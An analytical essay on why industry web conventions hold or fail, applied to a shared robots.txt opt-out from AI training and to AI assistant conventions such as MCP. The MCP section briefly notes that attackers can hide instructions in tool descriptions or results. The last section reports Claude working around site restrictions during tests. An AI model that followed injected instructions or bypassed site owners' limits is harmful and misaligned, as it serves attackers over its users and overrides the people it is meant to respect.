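Ignoring a convention has consequences when a platform bans a covert bot, a browser maker puts a warning on an insecure page, or a state fines a retailer. Nobody imposed such consequences for ignoring Do Not Track. But Do Not Track also went years without an agreed text and asked companies to give up revenue, so we can't tell from its failure alone which problem mattered most, though comparing it with the other cases narrows the possibilities.

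Six conditions are plausible candidates:

- Complying benefits the firm itself.
- The request is precise enough for everyone to know what counts as a breach.
- The request is cheap to implement. This covers technical work, not revenue that a firm gives up.
- Outsiders can see breaches.
- Someone can punish them.
- The side that resists is worse off if there is no agreement.

The table has two rows each for robots.txt and the bot laws, because the same rule gave different firms different incentives.

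| Case | Benefits the firm | Precise | Cheap | Visible breaches | Someone can punish | No agreement hurts the resisting side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, search engines | Yes: fewer useless pages to copy | Partly: developers read some rules differently | Yes: one small file per site | Yes: server logs record visits | Partly: a site can block a crawler | Partly: sites might block crawlers entirely | Held |
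| robots.txt, AI training crawlers | No: they lose the best pages | Partly: no rule for training | Yes: the same small file | Partly: bots can give false names | Partly: blocking may cost a site readers | No: copying continues | Mixed |
| Do Not Track | No: untracked advertisements earn less | Partly: a full text came late | Yes: one extra line to read | No: companies use the data out of sight | No: Congress passed no law | No: tracking continues | Failed |
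| Global Privacy Control | No: a similar loss, though smaller | Yes: state law defines a sale | Yes: consent software can read it | Partly: server-to-server transfers are hidden | Yes: states can fine | Yes: the duty applies anyway | Partly held |
| HTTPS | Partly: faster pages, new features | Yes: a browser can check it | No, until certificates became free | Yes: at every visit | Yes: browser makers can warn visitors | Yes: the warnings come anyway | Held |
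| Vulnerability deadlines | Partly: free testing, but costly fixes | Yes: a number of days | No: fixes take engineers' time | Yes: the finder knows the date | Yes: the finder can publish | Yes: the finder publishes anyway | Held with large vendors |
| Bot laws, companies' own chatbots | Partly: customers forgive a known bot more easily | Partly: "reasonable person" is vague | Yes: a line of text | Yes: anyone can open the chat | Yes: most of the laws carry penalties | Yes: the duty applies anyway | Probably holds |
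| Bot laws, covert accounts | No: the scheme needs the lie | Partly: the same vague wording | Yes: a line of text | No: the fake person looks real | Partly: platforms can ban accounts | No: the deception continues | Probably fails |

The results for the bot laws are guesses based on incentives, not on measured compliance, so they can't count as evidence for the conditions.

### What separated success from failure

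Ease of implementation did not separate the successes from the failures. Advertising networks could recognise a Do Not Track request by reading one extra line, but almost none acted on it. Fixing a security flaw can take several engineers away from other work, yet vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Price mattered more for small websites, which gained little from HTTPS and adopted it more readily once certificates were free.

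Precision also doesn't explain which conventions held. Search engines obeyed robots.txt for decades while developers disagreed about its details, and advertisers kept ignoring Do Not Track after its text was complete. Precision mainly helps whoever has to prove a breach. A state can't easily fine a company for selling data without defining a sale, but there is little room to argue about whether a 90-day deadline has passed.

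A convention can hold simply because firms benefit from following it. Search engines had little use for most of the pages that site owners put off limits through robots.txt, so they needed little policing. But conventions can also hold without that benefit, as the convention of fixing software flaws promptly has, even though many vendors would rather fix them later.

When following a convention isn't otherwise in firms' interest, they need to expect punishment for breaking it, so breaches must be visible and someone must be able to act on them. Browsers could always detect which sites lacked HTTPS, but most sites stayed on HTTP while there was no penalty for doing so. Global Privacy Control is a signal similar to Do Not Track, but ignoring it can lead to fines, and a substantial minority of sites in the largest study obeyed it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of punishment, because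 certificates became cheaper while browser pressure grew, and Global Privacy Control asks for less than Do Not Track did.

Browser makers punished sites that didn't adopt HTTPS, state regulators punish companies that ignore Global Privacy Control, and security researchers punish violations without any official power. Browser makers can penalise every violation automatically, while a regulator has to choose a few companies to investigate. This difference is probably one reason why compliance is patchier with Global Privacy Control than with HTTPS.

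The last condition, that failure to agree hurts the resisting side, nearly always appears in the table together with the power to punish. The cases therefore can't show whether it matters separately, but there is good reason to think it does. Punishment deters firms from breaking an existing rule, but if firms lose nothing while the talks drag on, they can prevent the rule from ever existing, as the advertisers did.

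These cases suggest that a convention holds if firms benefit from complying even without enforcement, or if someone can see breaches and punish them without the offenders' consent. This rule is drawn from the same cases, so testing it requires others.

### P3P and the policies nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard the W3C published in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in code that a browser could compare with the user's settings. A site could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes that summarised how it used cookies. Microsoft gave third-party sites a strong reason to send one. By default, Internet Explorer 6 rejected their cookies if they sent no compact policy, or if they disclosed in it that they collected personal information without offering users a choice.

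Many sites sent faulty P3P policies, even though P3P had a gatekeeper and an automatic penalty and so should have held by the rule above. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34 per cent. Some errors were probably typing mistakes, such as OPT for OTP, and counting each domain only once lowers the rate to 24 per cent. But 79 per cent of the sites also lacked the full policy that the standard required.

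Some of the errors looked deliberate. Cranor (2012) reports in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* that Amazon's policy consisted of the made-up code "AMZN" and that Facebook's once read "HONK". Thousands of sites used identical faulty policies, which Cranor's team traced to several blog posts and a support page on Microsoft's website.

The trick worked because Internet Explorer only looked for combinations of codes that were listed as unacceptable. It didn't check whether the codes were real, and it accepted the cookies of 98 per cent of the sites with invalid policies. A site with an honest policy ran a greater risk of having its cookies blocked. Cranor thinks Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's cookies on other companies' sites if Facebook had described its practices accurately.

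Regulators could have punished firms for false P3P policies. Officials from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a deceptive one.

P3P shows that the rule needs a stricter definition of visibility. The party that punishes has to see what a firm does, or at least check that the firm's statement about it is true. Internet Explorer checked only whether the statement was acceptable, so it increased adoption without securing compliance.

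### ads.txt and the buyers who demanded it

The ads.txt file guards against domain spoofing, in which a fraudster sells advertising space by falsely claiming it is on a well-known site such as CNN's. The advertisement then appears on a worthless site or nowhere at all. The technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau introduced ads.txt in May 2017. A publisher posts a text file at a fixed address, such as example.com/ads.txt, listing the companies allowed to sell its space, and buyers can refuse offers from anyone else.

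An ads.txt file took only a few hours to create, according to Digiday's *‘It can be good to have a big stick’*, and it protected publishers from counterfeiters. But only 13 per cent of the 10,000 most popular domains that sold advertising had one after about 100 days. When a consultant asked on Twitter why publishers were slow to adopt it, 63 per cent of about 100 respondents blamed a poor understanding of the benefits (Digiday's *Ads.txt, created to help publishers fight fraud, isn’t being adopted by publishers*).

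That autumn Google announced that several of its advertising products would use the files to filter out unauthorised sellers. By the end of October, 44 per cent of the domains had one. Digiday cautions that other buyers and trade groups were also pressing publishers, but several people in the industry gave Google most of the credit.

Google's first filter blocked unlisted sellers only when a publisher had posted a file, so publishers without one faced no penalty. Publishers seem to have been reacting partly to what they expected next, and Google did later announce that by December 2018 its buying tools would default to buying only authorised space. Adoption of the mobile app version also started slowly, then surged as buying platforms began to require it, according to AdExchanger's *Heads Up, App Publishers*.

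Compliance improved too. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, Bashir, Arshad and colleagues examined about 100,000 popular sites, adding newly popular ones over time. By April 2019, 62 per cent of the sites that sold advertisements by automated auction had an ads.txt file. They also checked whether the companies selling each publisher's advertising space were listed in its file. The share of publishers with no detected violations rose from 46 per cent in April 2018 to 77 per cent a year later.

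Violations were more common further along the chain of resales, where less reputable companies tend to trade. Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether fraud itself fell. A later study, *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022), found so many false or inconsistent entries, especially on misinformation sites, that buyers could not reliably trace ad space to its source.

Ads.txt mostly fits the rule, but it shows that a benefit to the firm may not be enough if that benefit depends on what others do. Publishers gained little from posting a list until buyers read it, and buyers could not insist on lists while few publishers had them. Google's announcement helped solve this coordination problem by making publishers believe that buyers would check. Buyers also had their own reason to enforce ads.txt, because they were paying for counterfeit ad space.

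### DNSSEC and the registries that paid for it

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the records that translate a name such as example.com into a network address, which makes it harder for an attacker to send visitors to a false address. Engineers introduced it in 1997, but by 2025 only 7 per cent of domains had a complete chain of signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). A larger share of users' address lookups, 36 per cent, go through a server that checks signatures, but CircleID points out that this mostly reflects the choices of internet providers, not domain owners.

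Anyone can check whether a domain has signatures, but its owner faces no penalty for leaving them out and gains little directly from adding them. The rule therefore predicts low adoption.

DNSSEC adoption differed sharply between domain endings that used the same technology. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) found correct signatures on only 1 per cent of .com, .net and .org domains. The share was around half for the Dutch .nl and Swedish .se domains (*Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment*). The registries that manage .nl and .se gave discounts on signed domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public. Many registrars supported DNSSEC properly for these two endings but not for others, so a lack of technical skill can't explain the difference.

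The discounts were only a few per cent, so they mattered mainly to big registrars. If a registry charges €4 a year per domain and takes 5 per cent off for signed ones, a registrar saves 20 cents a year on each. A registrar that spends €50,000 a year running DNSSEC would then need 250,000 signed domains to break even. Norway's registry offered a similar discount, and by September 2018 ten registrars accounted for 98.4 per cent of the country's signed domains, according to *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* by SIDN, the Dutch registry. SIDN gives most of the credit to discounts, though Norway also paid for training and some registries helped to develop the software.

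A reward can therefore replace a penalty, because raising *b* in the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF* has the same effect as raising *qF*. Rewards need checking too, and SIDN now pays only for domains signed with secure, modern methods (SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*).

DNSSEC also shows that technical difficulty can decide whether a convention spreads when firms have little other reason to adopt it. Of the 20 largest registrars that Chung and colleagues tested, only three supported DNSSEC when they managed a customer's address records themselves, and one of them charged $35 a year for it. Customers who used an outside company such as Cloudflare had to copy a record from that company to their registrar, and 40 per cent never completed the process.

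The rule predicted DNSSEC's slow spread and, less precisely, what happened with ads.txt, but it got P3P wrong. With a revised definition of visibility it fits all three, though it has not yet passed a test on a new case.

### How the IETF explains success

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, has published two studies of why protocols spread. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew on eight case studies and concluded that a new protocol's success depends most on meeting a real need and being useful to early adopters before everyone else has it. A protocol spreads most easily when the people who do the work of adopting it also benefit most.

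They found that good technical design had little effect on early success. For example, WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, had serious flaws but spread widely because the owner of any network could switch it on without waiting for others and had no alternative. This agrees with the six-condition comparison that a firm's own benefit matters a great deal and that a well-written specification cannot make up for poor incentives.

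Usefulness to early adopters would make a good seventh condition. A website that switches to HTTPS protects its visitors at once, but a signed domain protects only visitors whose internet provider checks signatures. The domain's owner may also need a registry, a registrar and a hosting company to cooperate first. This condition would not have saved Do Not Track, though. An advertising network could have honoured the signal without waiting for the others, but it would have borne the loss alone.

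Thaler and Aboba mention that governments can encourage or require adoption, but they say little about catching firms that break a rule. That omission is reasonable for most of the protocols they studied. A computer that doesn't follow the internet's basic rules can't communicate with the others, so its owner has no reason to cheat. Their advice suits coordination problems like these much better than temptation problems, where a firm can gain by breaking the rule.

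Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, pays more attention to resistance. Thaler recommends spelling out what each party would gain or lose, and lists regulation as one way to make not adopting less attractive. When rivals fear losing customers by moving first, an independent organisation can get them to move together. Thaler credits the Internet Society with doing this for World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated switch to a newer system of internet addresses. A common start date would have helped Do Not Track much less, because each advertising network would still have earned more by resuming tracking the next day.

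Thaler and Aboba also warn that a typical protocol needs five to ten years before anyone can call it a failure. Do Not Track had about eight years from when Firefox added it to when the W3C group ended. Global Privacy Control dates from 2020, and most of the fines in California came in 2025 or later, so its place in the table could still change.

### What the objections take away

Six conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only eight rows drawn from six conventions. That is far too few to say how much each condition matters, or to prove that any of them is necessary. The negative findings are safer, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. Do Not Track shows that a convention can fail even when the request is easy to make, and P3P shows that one can fail even when a gatekeeper penalizes noncompliance.

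Hindsight is a more serious problem for the ratings. Someone filling in the table in early 2011, when the FTC was pressing for action, might well have written that the government could punish advertisers who ignored Do Not Track. The "No" in that cell reflects Congress's later failure to act. The table is therefore less useful for forecasting than it looks, since a forecaster would have to guess whether a threat was real.

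Some people anticipated these problems. In 1997 the technology analyst Esther Dyson wrote, in a remark that Cranor quotes, that industry disclosure schemes often fail without strong pressure from government or the public. In January 2002 Cranor (2002) warned on a W3C mailing list about a proposed trick in which a site would send a compact policy that satisfied Internet Explorer's filters, along with an extra code that the browser ignored and that meant, in effect, "just kidding". During the Do Not Track talks, Cranor wrote that users could not rely on such standards until regulators enforced them. These warnings show that the importance of enforcement could be seen at the time, but they are weak evidence that anyone can predict failures reliably, because people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

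The choice of cases also favors famous conventions. Do Not Track and HTTPS attracted attention because companies fought over them or because billions of people used the result. Conventions that firms follow without argument rarely make news, and many failures also go unnoticed. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* says that people debating online privacy had largely forgotten the industry's first round of self-regulation, which began in the late 1990s. The cases therefore can't show how often conventions succeed. They probably also exaggerate the need for punishment, since conventions that suit everyone are the least likely to become famous.

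The last objection is that several of the successes were hardly voluntary. State law requires companies to honour Global Privacy Control, and browser makers left the remaining HTTP sites little choice but to adopt HTTPS. Google had similar influence over ads.txt. Of the popular sites in one index that had an ads.txt file, 99 per cent authorised at least one Google account to sell their ad space (AdExchanger's *Google’s Long-Tail Ads.txt Takeover; The New Barnacles Of Digital Media* (2022)). A publisher that ignored Google's wishes risked losing much of its income.

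Without these cases, the evidence supports only a much narrower claim, that rival firms will keep a convention voluntarily when it suits them. Among the conventions that firms could refuse without facing a law or a dominant company, robots.txt held with search engines because they gave up so little by obeying it, while Do Not Track failed. Vulnerability deadlines are borderline, since a vendor never has to agree to them but can't stop the researcher from publishing. When a convention doesn't suit firms, the successful cases show how someone outside the agreement can make them comply, but not that firms will restrain themselves.

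## The shared opt-out from AI training as a test

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would all treat the same robots.txt instruction as a request not to train AI on a website's pages. None of them had started to honour it, so a prediction about whether they will comply could still prove wrong. That makes the instruction a useful test of the rule drawn from older conventions.

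### How the list of uses shrank

The instruction came out of a long argument at the IETF, which set up an AI Preferences working group in early 2025. According to minutes published in July (IETF, 2025), the group's task was to let people express preferences about how companies collect and process content for AI. It hoped to submit two documents in August, one defining the uses a site could allow or refuse and the other explaining how to attach those preferences to a page.

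The list of uses got shorter as the talks went on.

| Version | Uses a site could allow or refuse |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

The IETF group's July 2025 draft included the term "AI use", but the September version did not. The group put the September version to a last call, a final check for objections, which ended without consensus. *WG Last Call* (Nottingham, 2025) lists its end date as 18 September. Five days later, the deadline for the documents was extended by a year to August 2026, according to the group's history in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In slides from that October, the group's chairs recalled that participants had appeared to be converging after a meeting in Brussels.

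Search was the main difficulty. The chairs explained in an IETF update at the end of October 2025 that search engines use AI throughout their systems, whatever the results page looks like. A site that refused all "AI use" might therefore have disappeared from ordinary search results. The chairs suggested that preferences describe the purpose of the processing instead of the technology.

Another candidate, "AI output", would have covered what a system shows its users but not what happens inside it. It had seemed promising at a meeting in Zurich, but by March 2026 participants had criticised it too, according to the IETF's minutes. Some also worried that sites that opted out of training would disappear from search results, which they saw as an imbalance of power. By then the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms and were trying to finish a "minimum viable product".

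The definitions that remained by August 2026 were fairly precise. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines training as using a page or file to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Search covers applications whose main purpose is to select items and direct people to them. Each result has to link to the original, and summaries don't count as search. A search company may still train models on the pages, as long as it uses those models only for search.

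Suppose a cookery site allows search but refuses training. A search engine may train its ranking system on the recipes and show a link with a short excerpt, but a company may not train a general chatbot on them. If a chatbot looks up a recipe while answering a question and summarises it, neither category applies, and the site's preference is "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do in that case, and they warn that none of their text reflects a consensus of the group.

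### Three lines in robots.txt

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, takes the training category and puts it where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, calls the name in the top line a policy token. A company that supports the token looks for the group with that name and reads its paths in the usual way, so this site allows training on its press kit and refuses it on everything else.

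The group of rules for the shared token governs what a company does with a page, while the crawler's own rules still decide whether it may fetch the page. A crawler may therefore collect a page for a search index, but the company must then keep it out of the training data. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out that rules under an asterisk never apply to the token. A site that already bars every crawler therefore expresses no shared training preference until it adds a group for the token.

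The working group's method would add a new kind of line to robots.txt. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) gives the example "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". Older software can't interpret that line, and Google's parser drops lines it doesn't recognise. Kelley's version instead uses a new crawler name, or token, so an old parser reads it as rules for some other crawler. A crawler that isn't programmed to look for the token skips the group, and a company that wants to honour it can have its existing parser check for one more name. Google and Apple had already used the same approach for their own training opt-outs.

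Kelley's draft had no official standing when the companies backed it. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 a year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The working group had adopted the vocabulary and the Content-Usage method but had not yet considered the token. Kelley received several replies on the IETF's mailing list in the following week. On 6 November Mark Nottingham circulated a draft agenda for that month's IETF meeting in San Francisco and a poll about another meeting in February 2027, so the group evidently did not expect to finish in November.

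### What each company promised

| Company | Start | What the group covers there |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only, with a separate setting for AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training Gemini models, and using the pages in Gemini's answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training general-purpose generative models |
| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Training, as Kelley's draft defines it |

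*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives the dates for Google and Anthropic. As of 24 November, Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation still recorded only an intention to support the token.

The companies disagree about whether the shared group covers grounding, which means looking up pages while answering and basing the answer on them. Google will treat the group like its older Google-Extended name, which covers both training and grounding in the Gemini app. A newspaper that adds the three lines to refuse training will therefore also disappear from the sources for Gemini's answers, although Microsoft's Copilot can still cite it.

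Microsoft's settings are more detailed. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an extra option that lets Microsoft's own products use a page in answers but withholds it from the grounding services Microsoft sells to others. But Microsoft is also retiring NoArchive and NoCache, two older page settings that publishers had used to limit its AI. A publisher that relies on them and does nothing by 1 March 2027 loses its restrictions. Some publishers will probably miss the deadline, since they have little reason to read Bing's blog when their settings have worked for years.

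### Why four rivals moved on the same day

One instruction would save website owners work, as the companies all said. Many of the news publishers that IPTC tracks keep long lists of AI crawlers to disallow, and each has to revise its list whenever a company launches or renames a crawler. On 23 November 2026, Google documented 12 crawlers and fetchers that it had already been running. Most had nothing to do with training, but until then a site owner who found one in the server logs could not have looked it up in Google's list.

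A shared opt-out saves site owners work, and it probably also helps AI companies keep access to sites. An owner who can refuse training in three lines has less reason to block AI companies altogether, and the companies still need fresh pages for search and for answers.

European rules are another reason. Cooper traces the IETF's work partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed the code. A company that has promised to follow such signals would presumably prefer one that its own engineers helped define to a dozen that publishers invented separately.

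Competition regulators have pressed Google in particular, since few sites can risk blocking its main crawler. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted on giving websites more control over how Google's AI search features use their pages. Google replied in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it had offered publishers a range of controls for years. In March 2026 it told the CMA that it was developing specific opt-outs, and by June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land. The requirement covers training as well as AI search features.

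Google began testing a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written search answers, without changing the site's ordinary ranking. The switch does not stop AI training, according to PPC Land, so a separate training control still matters. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google had not yet given site owners the click data they would need to decide whether to opt out.

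Lawsuits are a weaker explanation, at least in the United States, where Judge Stein had ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not count as breaking an access control. Honouring an opt-out may still help a company in court or in public, since it can argue that anyone who objected had an easy way to say so. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary, and the company published *Fair use benefits everyone* the same day. OpenAI seems to want to offer the opt-out without conceding that it needs permission.

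Honouring the token also costs each company less if its rivals do the same. Suppose it costs a company $30 million a year, of which $20 million comes from customers who switch to rivals that trained their models on the pages it left out. If the main rivals leave out the same pages, most of the $20 million loss disappears.

### What Cooper thinks is missing

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, expects that support from the four companies could make the token the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides. Her main complaint is that the token doesn't cover search. The working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the entire web search market, could have made it simple to allow search while refusing AI training. A competing Internet-Draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), had already proposed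 preferences for both.

Cooper also argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. A publisher may worry less about a model learning from an old article than about an assistant summarising today's article so well that nobody clicks on it. Cooper notes, too, that OpenAI had contributed little to the working group, although it described its announcement as strengthening its "continued participation".

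The companies can answer part of this. Microsoft announced its grounding controls the same day, Google has its search switch, and OpenAI says its existing crawler controls will stay. Training was also the category closest to agreement, and settling the others first could have taken years, as defining tracking did in the Do Not Track talks.

Cooper is right that a search preference would have been easy to add, but it would not have covered AI summaries. Under the August vocabulary, if a site allows search and refuses training, its preference about chatbots summarising its pages is still unknown. Only a category for AI answers would let the site state that preference, and the working group was still arguing about one in November. For now each company decides for itself, which is why the same three lines affect Gemini's answers but not Copilot's.

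### How an outsider could detect training

As with Google-Extended, a site's server logs can't reveal a breach of the shared token, so an outsider has to test the model itself.

If a model recites an article, that is good evidence that the text was in its training data, but developers try to prevent recitation, and a model can learn from a page without being able to repeat it. A planted test is more sensitive. Suppose a publisher writes two versions of an odd sentence for each of 1,000 pages, tosses a coin to decide which to print, and keeps the other secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher checks to which version the model assigns a higher probability.

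A model that was not trained on the pages should rank the printed version higher about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance that such a model would do so at least 560 times is below one in 10,000.

Training on a page only once may have a much smaller effect. If it raises the match rate only from 50 to 52 per cent, the publisher needs about 5,600 pages before the expected excess reaches three standard deviations. That is feasible for a large newspaper but not for a potter with a 30-page website. The test also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

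Even a clear result would not show how the text got into the training data. Someone may have copied the pages to another site that has no opt-out, or the company may have collected them before the publisher added the group. Courts and regulators can demand a company's records, but they need a reason to do so. Until then, a site owner who cares strongly about training should keep the old rules for individual training crawlers alongside the new group, because breaches of those rules leave a trace.

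### Firms outside the four

OpenAI has encouraged other AI providers to honour the signal, and reading it takes little work. Amazon and Meta seem most likely to follow, since their crawlers obeyed a complete ban in the San Diego tests. ByteDance's Bytespider failed the tests at both universities, and a robots.txt group under a different name gives ByteDance no new reason to comply.

Some developers train on collections that others have gathered, such as Common Crawl's archive, and never visit the sites themselves. Copying a page does not copy the site's robots.txt file. On 6 November JF Farny asked the working group's mailing list who is bound by a reading of robots.txt, and for how long. Photographers can partly avoid losing the opt-out by putting it inside the image file, so that it is copied with the image, but plain text on a web page has nowhere to put one.

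### What the six conditions predict

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits the firm | Partly | Sites may keep admitting its crawlers for other uses |
| Precise | Partly | "Training" is nearly settled, but Google adds grounding |
| Cheap to implement | Yes | Existing software can read the group |
| Visible breaches | Rarely | Training leaves no trace in a site's logs |
| Someone can punish | Partly | Regulators could act if they had evidence |
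| No agreement hurts the resisting side | Partly | Sites can still block crawlers, and the CMA's order binds Google anyway |

Ignoring the token would be easier to punish than ignoring Do Not Track was, because all four AI companies have made a public promise that the FTC could try to enforce. But breaches are so hard to detect that compliance will depend mainly on how much the companies have to give up.

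Whether an AI company gains by honouring the opt-out depends on how many sites use it. Suppose excluding each percentage point of its training text costs a company $1 million a year, and complying brings it $8 million in goodwill and continued access. If 5 per cent of the text carries the opt-out, the company gains by complying even if nobody checks. If large hosting companies switch the opt-out on by default and the share rises to 60 per cent, complying costs $60 million. By the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, the expected penalty *qF* would then have to reach $52 million. With a 2 per cent chance of being caught and punished, the penalty itself would have to be $2.6 billion.

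Turning the opt-out on by default would also give AI companies an excuse to ignore it. Advertisers used the same excuse when Internet Explorer turned on Do Not Track by default, arguing that the signal no longer showed what users had chosen.

There is therefore perhaps an 85 per cent chance that all four companies will honour the token by the end of 2027, and about an 80 per cent chance that ByteDance will not have joined them by then. The four should keep complying while the opt-out covers a small part of the text they want, but become less compliant if hosts turn it on for everyone.

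Two outcomes would count against the rule. A planted test or a court case could provide good evidence that one of the four companies trained on opted-out pages from its own crawls while few sites were using the token. Or a default opt-out could cover most of the web and the companies could still honour it for years, with no regulator checking their records.

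## How AI assistants connect to tools and visit websites

An AI assistant can't use other companies' software unless it follows the conventions for connecting to it, whereas an AI company could ignore the shared training opt-out and still have a working assistant. Rival firms have adopted the connection conventions quickly, but they still disagree about what an assistant owes the websites it visits.

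### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets AI assistants use outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Without a common format, each assistant's maker has to build a separate connection to each tool, so six assistants and 1,000 tools would need 6,000 connections. With a common format, each assistant and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 1,006.

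Suppose someone has linked an assistant to a calendar service and asks it to find a free afternoon.

1. The assistant's software asks the calendar company's server for a list of its tools.
2. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The AI model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool.
4. The software sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.
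5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses in its answer.

The message in step 4, slightly shortened, could look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_free_time",
            "arguments": {"from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

The model chooses tools from their descriptions, so the calendar company can add a new one without any AI company changing its software.

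Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April. By December, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and 10,000 servers were active, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). Its ready-made code had more than 97 million downloads a month, far more than the number of developers, because automated systems often download the same code again when they rebuild a program.

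In Katz and Shapiro's model, a market leader may resist a common format. ChatGPT had many more users than Claude, but OpenAI probably had more to gain by adopting MCP, since other companies had already built MCP servers that ChatGPT could use. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* also credits MCP's growth to being open from the start.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the non-profit Linux Foundation manages. Rivals now have less reason to fear that Anthropic will change the format to suit Claude. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for a membership that gives them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and new projects, according to The Stack. Smaller developers can use MCP freely but have less say in its future.

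Firms have much less reason to follow MCP's security rules than its message format. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This matters because an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description or results, and the model may follow them. But an assistant that never asks for permission still works with every server, and some users will prefer it because it interrupts them less. Download counts don't measure whether firms follow the security rules.

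### AGENTS.md and llms.txt

OpenAI contributed a simpler convention, AGENTS.md, to the same foundation (Linux Foundation, 2025). AGENTS.md is a text file that programmers keep with a project's code to tell AI coding agents how to work on it, for example which tests to run before finishing. A programmer benefits as soon as one agent reads the file, and if several do, the programmer doesn't need to maintain separate instructions for each. An agent that ignores the file does worse work, which the programmer is likely to notice.

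A website owner can publish a similar guide for AI systems, called llms.txt, which lists the site's most useful pages with short descriptions. Many owners have done so, but AI companies have shown little interest. According to a PPC Land headline, adoption grew 8.8-fold, and 97 per cent of the files received no AI requests.

An llms.txt file takes about as much effort to write as an AGENTS.md file, but the makers of coding agents need the information in AGENTS.md, whereas an assistant can usually find a website's pages through search. An AI company also has reason to distrust a site's description of itself, since the owner wants visitors. Google gave publishers a reason to post ads.txt files by announcing that it would check them, but no major AI company has made a similar announcement about llms.txt.

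### When a person asks for the page

Much of the dispute about AI assistants visiting websites is over whether user-triggered fetchers have to follow robots.txt. These fetchers load a page because someone asked an assistant a question.

| Company | Fetcher | Company's position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | It may not apply |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | They generally ignore it |
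| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | It generally ignores it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | It obeys |

On 9 December 2025, the day the Agentic AI Foundation launched, OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from its documentation's list of programs that site owners could manage through robots.txt. It kept its two crawlers, GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, on the list. ChatGPT-User visits web pages at a user's request, and OpenAI now states that "because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply". Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* reports that the consultant Pieter Serraris noticed the change.

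Google gives the same reason for all its user-triggered fetchers. Its list of these fetchers includes older kinds of service, such as a program that reads web pages aloud. In March 2026, Google added Google-Agent, which browses and carries out tasks for users.

Anthropic promises site owners that it won't retrieve their pages to answer a user's question if they disallow Claude-User, and that it won't bypass CAPTCHAs. These promises cover its crawlers and fetchers, while a separate document covers the browsers it hosts for Claude to carry out tasks in. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

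Perplexity has argued that its assistant isn't a crawler because it doesn't collect pages in advance. If someone asks for restaurant reviews, the assistant fetches and summarises a few relevant pages at that moment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*. The argument has some historical support, since robots.txt was created in 1994 out of concern about programs that followed links from page to page by themselves. Ordinary browsers have never checked the file, and it would be odd to require blind people's screen readers to check it.

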